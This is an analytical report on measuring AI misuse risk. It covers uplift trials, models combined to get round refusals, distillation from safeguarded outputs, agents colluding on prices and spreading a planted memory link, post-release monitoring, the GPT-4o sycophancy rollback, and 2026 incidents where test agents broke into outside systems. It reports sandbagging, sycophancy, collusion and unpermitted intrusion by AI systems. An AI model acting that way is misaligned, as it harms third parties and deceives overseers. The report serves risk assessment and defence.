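Amazon found material uplift only for radiological weapons. It then trained the model further to resist requests for help with them and updated its content filters. When it repeated the tests, the model no longer crossed the threshold. If someone found a way around the new protections, the first result would be a better guide than the second to how much the model could help them.

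Reflection AI's trial is much harder to interpret. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 also scored zero, and one person's score of 56 accounts for most of the difference between the groups. Without that person, the average for Kimi K3 would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Some of the zeros for Beam may therefore be due to refusals, and anyone with the right skills can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

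Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Its study had no comparison group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift from either model. The low scores are still somewhat reassuring, because a person's gain from a model cannot exceed their total score. But one of ten novices scored 56 with Kimi K3, and ten people are too few to show how often that would happen.

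Trials with experts have given mixed results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the uplift Anthropic measured across a whole biological attack plan has been low and uncertain, and has not risen steadily from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 gave less uplift than expected, possibly because it detected that it was in a trial and gave less help than it could. If so, a trial with people would have the same weakness as an automated test.

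### AI in the comparison group

In real life, people without access to a new model can often use another one. Suppose a model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points over no AI, and 40% of the comparison group use an equally good rival. Those people also gain 10 points, which lifts the average for their group by 4:

> Measured uplift = 10 − (0.4 × 10) = 6 percentage points

Under a pre-AI baseline, the correct answer is 10. The 6 is wrong because 40% of the comparison group used the rival, and the developer meant to compare against people using no AI. If the developer knows how many people used the rival, and that the rival was equally good, it can correct the figure by dividing 6 by 0.6, the share of the group who used no AI.

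A post-AI baseline should include use of the rival, because those 40% would have had the help anyway and the release adds nothing for them. But 6 points is the right figure only if 40% of real attackers would also use the rival. The model adds nothing if all of them would, and the full 10 points if none would.

A developer can avoid this confusion by running three groups: one without AI, one with the best rival and one with the new model. Comparing the third group with the first gives the pre-AI figure. For the post-AI figure, the developer can compare the third group with an average of the first two, weighted by the share of attackers it thinks would use the rival. This costs more, but the developer can change that share later without repeating the trial.

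Secret AI use by people assigned to work without it also makes uplift harder to detect, because it shrinks the difference between the groups. The number of people needed is proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so detecting 6 points instead of 10 takes almost three times as many. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the internet group's devices and network, then asked the group at the end whether they had used it. Four of the 76 admitted occasional use, and removing them did not change any conclusion.

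The opposite problem arises if people in the group given the model don't use it. Suppose 20% of them never use the model and 40% of the comparison group use the rival. Then 80% of one group and 40% of the other use AI, and the trial will show an uplift of only 4 points.

### From a trial to an estimate of harm

A trial can help estimate the two chances of success in the formula for misuse harm, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage they will do. Even those estimates come from volunteers, who differ from real attackers.

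People with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Amazon excluded experts from its testing because they could plan an attack without help, but they may still plan a better one with AI.

Attackers may also have more money than the volunteers, so they could buy equipment or hire a specialist to get past an obstacle that stopped the volunteers. This could make the model's advice more useful or unnecessary. Attackers also have to hide what they are doing, unlike volunteers in a laboratory.

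Repeated attempts can change the size of the effect. Suppose a model raises the chance of completing one stage of an attack from 6.6% to 13.2%. For an attacker who can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 50% to 76%. The model no longer doubles the chance of success, but it adds about 26 percentage points instead of about 7.

The number of attackers matters just as much. Suppose each group makes one attempt a year at the stage above, and has a 10% chance of getting through all the other stages. The model then raises each group's overall chance from 0.66% to 1.32%. The added harm depends on how many groups there are:

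| Groups that try each year | Extra successful attacks a year | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | One every 30 years |
| 20 | 0.13 | One every 8 years |
| 80 | 0.53 | One every 2 years |

The trial result is the same in every row. A developer could run a perfect trial and still misjudge the harm by a factor of 16 because it did not know how many groups would try.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) warns that developers can underestimate risk if they ignore attackers' incentives, and overestimate it if they ignore the obstacles society puts in attackers' way. In November 2026, AI Frontiers also published an argument that experts with AI help could be far more dangerous than the novices in most studies. If so, the most dangerous group may also be the hardest to study, because researchers have far fewer experts than students to recruit.

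### Who knows about real attackers

Police learn from arrests and seized equipment how far a plot had got and what its members could do. Intelligence services may know which groups want a weapon, how much money they have and whom they are trying to recruit. Biologists, chemists and security engineers know which stages of an attack are hardest and what usually goes wrong. A developer can hire people with this knowledge, but much of the information is secret, and sharing some of it with a company would endanger sources.

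Amazon's graders included specialists in terrorism and organised crime, many with long careers in the police, the military or intelligence. Gupta and colleagues also used records of past plots to set the probability of success a plan needed before they counted the model's help as reliable. Of 387 chemical plots in one database, 55% led to the use of a weapon, and 3% caused at least 100 casualties.

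Records for other weapons are very sparse. Only three of 42 radiological plots (7%) led to the use of a weapon, and with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 20%. The records also omit undiscovered plots, and most of the recorded attackers had no AI to help them. After a model is released, records of actual AI misuse can fill some of these gaps.

When data are secret or don't exist, risk models use experts' estimates instead. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat ability scores as inputs to such a model, and say that developers often stop at the scores and leave out how attackers behave. They recommend a set procedure for questioning experts, with checks on how accurate their estimates tend to be. Each expert gives a range instead of a single number. A computer can then draw thousands of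 combinations from these ranges and calculate the harm for each, which shows how uncertain the total is.

The risk model also has to account for correlations between its estimates. Suppose ten attackers each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, and ten better-funded attackers each make nine attempts, each with a 9% chance. The expected number of successes is 8.2. An analyst who multiplied the total of 100 attempts by the average attacker's 5% chance would get only 5, because the attackers who try most often are also the most likely to succeed.

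*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a model of this kind for novices who misuse an AI assistant. It estimates yearly risk by combining tests of how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards with experts' judgements about attackers. It assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm. If a better AI model cut that to one week, the calculation would leave out the fastest attackers until somebody changed the assumption.

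## Predicting use alongside other models, tools and agents

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but users can combine a model with others. In experiments for *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that two models can be dangerous together even if each seems safe alone. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complies. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks harmless and an easier part that is plainly harmful. The capable model did the difficult part and the weaker model did the easier one, so nobody had to bypass the capable model's safeguards.

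In one experiment, the models had to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in the experiment, nearly always refused and never succeeded alone. These are the results for four of the five weaker models:

| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
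| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

"Success alone" is the better of the weaker model's two results, from doing the whole task at once and from doing both parts of the split task. When one model did both parts, splitting the task helped very little and sometimes hurt.

Nobody could have predicted these gains by testing the models separately. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B did almost equally well alone, but Opus added 25 points to one and only 6 to the other. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model wrote the tasks and another, GPT-4, judged the programs. But mistakes in judging are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

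The formula for misuse harm uses the chance of success with the new model *and everything else available*. A developer that entered the result for Opus alone would have put that chance at 0%, even though one of the pairs succeeded about half the time.

### Results with newer models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested recent models on 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They chose questions that well-guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 scored 1.3% on its own because it refused almost every question. Paired with a weak model, it scored between 45% and 51%, depending on the method. The increase overstates GPT-5's contribution, since the weak model could have guessed some answers correctly. If each question had four options, guessing alone would score about 25%.

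Pairing with a weak model made much less difference to o3-mini, which refused less often. It scored 78% when asked directly and 81–82% when paired. GPT-5 looked safer than o3-mini by 76 points on direct requests, but by only 31 to 37 points when each was paired with a weak model. A developer that measures only direct requests will therefore overestimate how much its model's refusals protect people.

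Brown and colleagues suggest that developers monitor a user's requests over time instead of judging each one separately, which could expose requests that are harmful in combination. But a developer sees only the requests sent to its own model. An attacker can spread those requests over several accounts and run another model privately.

Combining models matters less if the more capable model has little to add. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that even the most helpful models were rarely more useful than basic information from the internet. Larger or newer models did not clearly score higher. What a model can write may not be the main limit on crimes like these.

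### New tools and scaffolds

Customers will connect a released model to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) examines "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new functions. Two legitimate skills can cause harm together if one finds the information that the other needs to take a dangerous action. Or a skill that reviews requests might comment that a request "appears documented", and the agent might later mistake the comment for formal approval. Checking each skill separately would not reveal either problem.

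A developer can simulate some of this use by connecting the model to widely used tools and giving it invented accounts and files, then count how often the model mistakes advice for permission. It should also try several strong scaffolds, because the choice of scaffold can change a score as much as it did for Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A developer cannot reproduce the private records, permissions and old software inside every customer's company. It also cannot test next year's tools, but it can test for weaknesses that any new tool might expose. If a model acts on a false approval from a tool made up for a test, it will probably act on one from a real tool too.

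### Further training

Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. If they do this through the developer's service, the developer keeps the weights and can inspect the training data, test each customised version and refuse to run an unsafe one. It can do none of this when customers fine-tune an open-weight model themselves.

OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss simulated what attackers might do with the open weights, but it could not cover training methods that nobody had invented yet or data that OpenAI did not have.

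Customers could also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A shop that trains a model to answer every question politely might make it less willing to refuse. Before release, a developer can fine-tune the model on a few typical customer datasets and measure whether refusals fall. This will give the developer an idea of how fragile the safeguards are, but not of what will happen when customers train the model on thousands of private datasets.

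### Training another model on the answers

Someone without a closed model's weights can still get some of its abilities by training another model on its answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hazardous chemistry, with models that are now old. Training an open model on a safeguarded model's answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. For example, if the open model had scored 20 and the frontier model 70, the training would have raised the open model's score to about 40.

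Releasing a model can therefore improve its rivals. When the developer compares its next model with the best open-weight one, the difference may look small partly because the open model learned from the developer's last release. A post-AI baseline would count that help as something attackers already had.

Before release, a developer can train today's open models on its own model's answers and measure how much they improve, but it cannot know how many answers other people will collect or how good next year's open models will be. If it discovers a problem after release, withdrawing its own model will not remove what open models have already learned from that model's answers.

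### When agents meet other agents

In the examples so far, a person combines the models, but agents that work for different people can also affect each other without anyone planning it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, as when two delivery agents each leave a parcel for the other to deliver. Agents with different goals may end up in conflict, even if each one faithfully serves its owner. Agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

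Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. They recommend testing groups of agents for dangerous abilities and running more open-ended simulations. They also want studies of how well the simulations match real use.

Even perfect tests of single agents could not guarantee that those agents are safe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe together. The proof uses agents specially constructed to be dangerous only with a matching partner, and it doesn't show how often this happens with real agents.

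### Collusion in simulated markets

Pricing is convenient to study in experiments because economists can calculate what the price would be under competition. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. They told some agents to care about long-term profit ("patient" agents) and others to care only about immediate profit.

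| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

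A developer that tested two copies of its model as sellers would have found prices 22% too high. This collusion got worse with three sellers and nearly disappeared with five. Most differences between agents weakened it, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

How the customer sets up the agents can matter just as much. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deploying agents in one simulated market. Some agents saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price every round. Others saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade with the first type of agent and 95% with the second.

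In a related market, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, and so did summarising the record. However, a customer may not be able to prevent collusion by hiding rivals' prices. When Bichler and colleagues paired two different types of agent, the one that couldn't see its rival's price still learned to charge more, because its rival kept prices high. This was a single run, so it shows only that this can happen. They conclude that evaluators need to test the parts of a pricing system together, although testing every combination is infeasible.

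### Errors that spread

A mistake by one agent can become another agent's starting point. Suppose 20 agents work in sequence, each has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and none of them corrects the others:

> Chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Agents can also pass an attack on to other agents. In a case described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than an agent's owner planted a link in its memory to a document of rules that outsiders could edit. The agent then sent the link to a second agent without being asked, so the attacker could influence both.

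The order in which agents act can also change the result. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the arrangement of agents affects safety, reports that reordering the same agents changed approval rates by up to 59 percentage points for one small model. A customer could have learned very little from the rate for only one order.

Cutting off communication between agents is not a reliable way to make them safer. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares pairs of runs, one in which a message reaches an agent and one in which it does not. When the agent needed information from another agent to act safely, delivering the message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. The tasks were artificial and involved one action each, so the figure is not an estimate for real workplaces.

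Pairing the runs also helps establish the cause of a failure. *SoK* (2026), a survey that audits 44 works on testing and benchmarks, warns that a failure within a group is not evidence that interaction caused it. The same agent might have failed alone. A developer therefore needs to give a single agent the same task for comparison, as *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) does before it tests groups that delegate work.

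### Faults that agents share

Agents can fail together without ever communicating. Suppose ten banks use AI to screen loan applications, and each bank's model misses 5% of the fraudulent ones. A fraudster sends the same application to all ten:

| | Fools at least one bank | Fools all ten | Average number of banks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models with independent mistakes | 40% | Almost never | 0.5 |
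| The same model at every bank | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |

When banks share a model, losses are rarer but much larger than when they use different ones. The developer's tests would show a 5% miss rate in both cases, so to tell which case applies, the developer would also need to know how many banks use its model. It may not know this if the banks buy the model through other companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work showing that errors become perfectly correlated when institutions use the same model. Buying from different developers may not fully solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

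It is hard to tell how similar two models are, because good models will agree on most easy questions even if they share no faults. An analyst therefore has to decide how much agreement to expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that changing this expectation can make apparent excess agreement almost disappear.

Some shared faults show up in a simulation. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. One customer might lose only a little from this bias, but if most shoppers used such agents, businesses would have a reason to compete on speed instead of quality.

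### How many combinations there are

Suppose there are 10 models and 20 tools:

> Pairs of a model and a tool = 10 × 20 = 200
>
> Pairs of models = (10 × 9) / 2 = 45
>
> Settings of two models with one tool = 45 × 20 = 900

Ten models and 20 tools give 900 possible settings of two models with one tool. With two tools instead of one, there are 8,550. An eleventh model would add 200 settings of two models with one tool. Five agents working in sequence can be arranged in 120 orders.

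The developer of one of the ten models needs to test only the settings that include its own model, which leaves 9 partners × 20 tools, or 180 settings. At 100 tasks per setting, that makes 18,000 runs. A large company could automate these runs, but it could not automate trials with people. If a trial needed 320 people for each setting, the company would have to recruit 57,600.

A developer could first test the 9 partners without tools and the 20 tools without partners, then test each of the three most helpful partners with each of the four most helpful tools. This would take 41 tests instead of the 180 needed to test every pair, but it would miss any partner and tool that are useful only together.

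### Choosing what to test

To test for misuse, a developer should use its threat models to choose which other models, tools or agents to combine with its model, because attackers can look for unusual combinations. It can go through each step of an attack, mark the steps its model can't or won't do, and test the model alongside whatever is most likely to be able to do them. One obvious choice is the strongest open-weight model with its refusals removed.

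Common configurations are a better guide to accidents than to attacks. If 10 of the 180 settings account for 90% of use, testing those 10 covers 90% of the occasions when something could go wrong by accident, but it might miss every setting that an attacker would choose.

A developer that first releases a model to a limited group, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can see which tools the group connects and then test those configurations, including some it had not thought of. But the first users are usually partners the developer trusts, who behave differently from attackers. A small group also can't show what happens when thousands of companies' agents trade with each other.

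Developers will need to revise their choice of which combinations to test, because every new model can be combined with all the existing ones. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing them for as long as a model is in use.

### Can a developer answer for every combination?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can look like any other business email, and the model that writes it may never receive the link. A developer could prevent this only by stopping the model from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

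If Jones and colleagues are right, holding a developer responsible for every combination of its model with others would be unreasonable, because almost any useful ability could help someone do harm with another model. They mention that a model good at summarising server logs could prepare material for someone to misuse with a weaker model, but could also help defenders spot an intrusion.

A developer can still test the combinations it can foresee, and it has been foreseeable since at least 2024 that people might pair a well-guarded model with an open-weight one. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best AI systems, and testing combinations would help. They would rather third parties led this work, because a developer that builds the strongest possible attack may discover a danger it cannot fix.

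The developer should also say which combinations it left out. It might report that it tested its model with the three strongest open-weight models available on a certain date, with a browser and a programming tool, but not after further training or in groups of more than two agents. A hospital planning to use ten agents together would then know that the developer had not tested a group that large, and could run its own trial before giving the agents access to patients' records.

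## Learning from use after release

A developer cannot test every combination of models and tools before release, but afterwards it can see some of the combinations people use. It can also start to count attempts at misuse and situations where accidents could happen, which it could only estimate before. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company uses monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents when it assesses risk.

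### What a developer can observe

A developer that runs its own service has account records, which show who pays, when they log in and how much they use the model. Several accounts that share a payment card may belong to one person, even if each looks ordinary. The developer can also run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on every conversation to block or flag the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of the company's practice, covers rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review. Staff decide the unclear cases and check the automated system's work.

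Classifiers mostly find the kinds of misuse they were designed to find, so Anthropic's Safeguards team, which includes threat intelligence specialists, also looks for new kinds. An investigator can start with one suspicious conversation and trace it to related accounts.

Users report only the problems they notice and care about. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud will not report it, and the victims may not know that a model wrote the letter that fooled them. Staged access, in which a small group gets the model first, lets the developer learn from a few failures before many people are exposed to them.

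Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a certain request is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. That request alone raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to about 3 in 100,000. If the developer can link ten such requests to one person, and each is independent evidence, the chance is much higher:

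> Odds that the user is an attacker ≈ 3¹⁰ / 100,000 ≈ 0.59, which is a chance of about 37%

A developer that checked each request separately and then deleted it would have seen only ten messages that looked almost harmless.

### Where its view ends

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days because, as *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, the most sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on those terms. Anthropic plans to let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage instead. Automated systems would still search the records for patterns, but they would send warnings to the customer, without requiring review by an Anthropic employee.

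OpenAI offers some customers "zero data retention", which means it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the safety systems compatible with this promise evaluate each interaction individually. It previewed a method for finding patterns across interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the customer's content. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

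Anthropic's arrangement should work well when a thief has stolen a customer's login, because the customer wants to know. It should work less well when the customer is committing fraud, because the warning then goes to the fraudster's own company. A narrow signal sent to the developer would reach someone independent of the customer, but staff who can't read the conversation may struggle to tell a real case from a false alarm.

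If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, the developer can't see how the model is used, including good uses. For example, OpenAI (2026) says that Hugging Face was using its own open-source models to reconstruct the July attack on its systems when the two companies first spoke. The developer of an open-weight model would learn about such work only if somebody reported it.

The developer also misses any steps that an attacker takes with another company's model, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Much of the harm happens offline. A developer may see someone ask for a convincing letter that appears to come from a bank, but it can't see whether a pensioner received the letter or how much money she lost.

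### Chains that nobody saw whole

Anthropic says that in recent months it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers, so the activity would have appeared under a legitimate company's name. Anthropic could examine what the intruder asked the model to do, but it would need the customer's help to find out how the intruder got the credentials, and the victims' help to find out what happened next.

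Two incidents from 2026 show more fully how evidence gets divided, although in both the attacker was a model under test, not a criminal. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems but did not know whose it was. OpenAI had the records of the agents responsible but had not connected them to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

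In the other case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. PyPI had the package, the owners of those systems had whatever traces it left, and Anthropic had a full transcript of the model's work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company identified the incident only when it reviewed old transcripts in July.

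The number of misuse cases a developer reports is therefore the result of several losses:

> Misuse a developer counts = total misuse × share on its own service × share it can examine × share it recognises

Suppose criminals misuse AI 10,000 times in a year, and half of those cases happen on one developer's service. If the developer can examine 60% of the cases on its service and recognises 30% of those it examines, it will count 900. If it recognises 60% the following year, the count will rise to 1,800 even if there is no more misuse. A rise in the number of banned accounts is therefore weak evidence about crime unless the developer also says how its detection changed.

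The developer can estimate what share of misuse it finds by comparing two separate ways of finding it. Suppose classifiers find 600 cases, investigators working from other leads find 300, and 180 cases are on both lists. The classifiers found 60% of the investigators' cases. If they find the same share of all misuse, the total is 600 / 0.6, or 1,000, and the two methods together missed 280. The true total is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the most obvious cases. Neither method measures misuse on other companies' services.

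### Rare failures among a billion users

Even a very large test can miss a failure that will happen thousands of times a week. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests that represent real use, and the model fails none of them. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean result 5% of the time:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

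After 100,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and each has one conversation a week:

> 1.2 billion × 3 / 100,000 = 36,000 failures a week

That is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The developer would need 36 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to 100 failures a week, and 3.6 billion, equal to three weeks of real use, to lower it to one.

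All this depends on the tests resembling what people do with AI systems, and a company's staff may not know enough about that. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, estimated that about a billion people already used general-purpose AI systems, in dozens of languages, and doubted that any company's testing team had fluent speakers of all of them. A developer can learn very little about failures in Tamil from a test set with no Tamil conversations, however many English ones it contains.

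Releasing a model in stages reduces the number of people exposed to a failure. If 1% of users get it first, then at a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 there would be 360 failures in the first week instead of 36,000. The developer can still learn plenty from 360 failures, as long as somebody recognises them.

Failures are hard to recognise because ordinary conversations vastly outnumber them. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the 36,000 failures and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other conversations. It will flag 32,400 failures a week, along with about 1.2 million harmless conversations, so fewer than 3% of the conversations it flags will be failures. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the developer will need about 1,000 full-time reviewers.

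A random sample requires much less review if the developer only wants to know how common a failure is. Careful reviewers who read 120,000 randomly chosen conversations would find between three and four failures on average, enough for a rough estimate. But the sample would not help the users in the other 35,996 or so cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some faults appear soon after release because they affect a large share of conversations. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

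OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new version generally did well on the standard test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their doubts. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive reactions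 in the A/B test.

OpenAI monitored early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Adding more users to the A/B test might not have helped. People tend to like agreement, so a test that measures approval can score a sycophantic model higher than an honest one. The company trained and checked the model with much the same signal, so the error in training looked like a success in the check. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it came from a different source.

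OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model and comment on it before its release. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Even perfectly designed tests that represented use in 2024 would have been out of date by the time of the update.

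The company could withdraw the model within days because it ran the service and had not released the weights. But its records don't show what users did in their own lives after the model encouraged them to act on impulse.

### When models in testing reached outside organisations

In 2026, several developers' models affected outsiders while being tested or used internally. The developers therefore had, in principle, a complete record of what the models did, but they often took months to notice what had happened.

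In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). InfoCom briefly reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

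| Affected party and developer | Event in 2026 | When the developer knew | When the affected party was told | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach one on 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of old test runs |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
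| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July, after it had found the attack itself | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July |

The harm varied. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patients' records in Australia, and the government rated the impact as low. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained some private data and many credentials. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

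Hugging Face was the only affected party known to have noticed the intrusion before a developer told it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. If that is typical, waiting for victims to complain would leave many incidents undiscovered.

The incidents were also rare enough that a moderately sized set of runs could miss them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems, about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 65% chance of containing none. Four of the six came from the same test, so they were not independent, and a batch without that test would have been even more likely to contain none.

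Outside evaluators can endanger third parties too. Anthropic's three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, the security company that also tested GLM-5.3. Neither company realised what had happened until the July review. Anthropic now wants the firms that build its tests to have the same monitoring and security that its internal systems have.

InfoCom describes the Google case as the first known incident of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest such incident dates from April. Anthropic did not discover its own incidents until late July, so anyone who compiled a list before then would have wrongly put the Google case first.

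### What would shorten the delays

In the Medicare case, 88 days passed between the agent's entry and 15 September, when the government took the portal offline:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the event until OpenAI noted it | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's note to its email | At least 29 days |
| From the email until someone read it | About 1.5 days |
| From reading the email to confirming the flaw and closing the portal | About 4 days |

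OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff checked the inbox once a day and often received hoaxes. A direct contact would have been better, but reading the email immediately would have saved less than two of the 88 days.

More continuous monitoring of test runs would shorten the first and longest stage. Companies also have to act on what they find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about some of the agents' activity or understand its significance.

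OpenAI said that during the second stage it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email, with a weekend in between. It could examine its own server, which OpenAI could not. A company does need to avoid false alarms, but if OpenAI had sent an early message marked as unconfirmed, the agency would probably have established the facts sooner than OpenAI could by investigating alone for another month.

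Anthropic's review shows that when one company reports an incident quickly, others can find similar cases of their own sooner. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic started looking for similar cases two days later and found all three the next day, although at least one had been in its records since April. If another developer had reported a similar case in May, Anthropic might have begun its search two months earlier.

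Public databases cannot yet provide that kind of warning. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on Claude, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is dated 30 July, the day Anthropic announced the incidents. The monitor classified them from an article, so it could not have listed them before somebody made them public. Developers would learn sooner if each of them privately reported cases to a shared record as soon as it found them.

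Such a record could also help victims. Hugging Face knew it was under attack several days before it knew who was responsible. If it could have sent the times and technical traces to every large developer at once, OpenAI might have searched its own records before its alert of 19 July.

Independent researchers often have nowhere suitable to report the flaws they find. Longpre, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that people who discover a flaw in an AI system tend to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media. In ordinary software security, he says, researchers have some legal protection, established websites for reporting flaws and the prospect of a reward. Google alone paid $12 million in rewards in a year. When he spoke in April 2025, AI companies had begun to offer some rewards, but most flaws specific to AI were not covered by similar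 arrangements.

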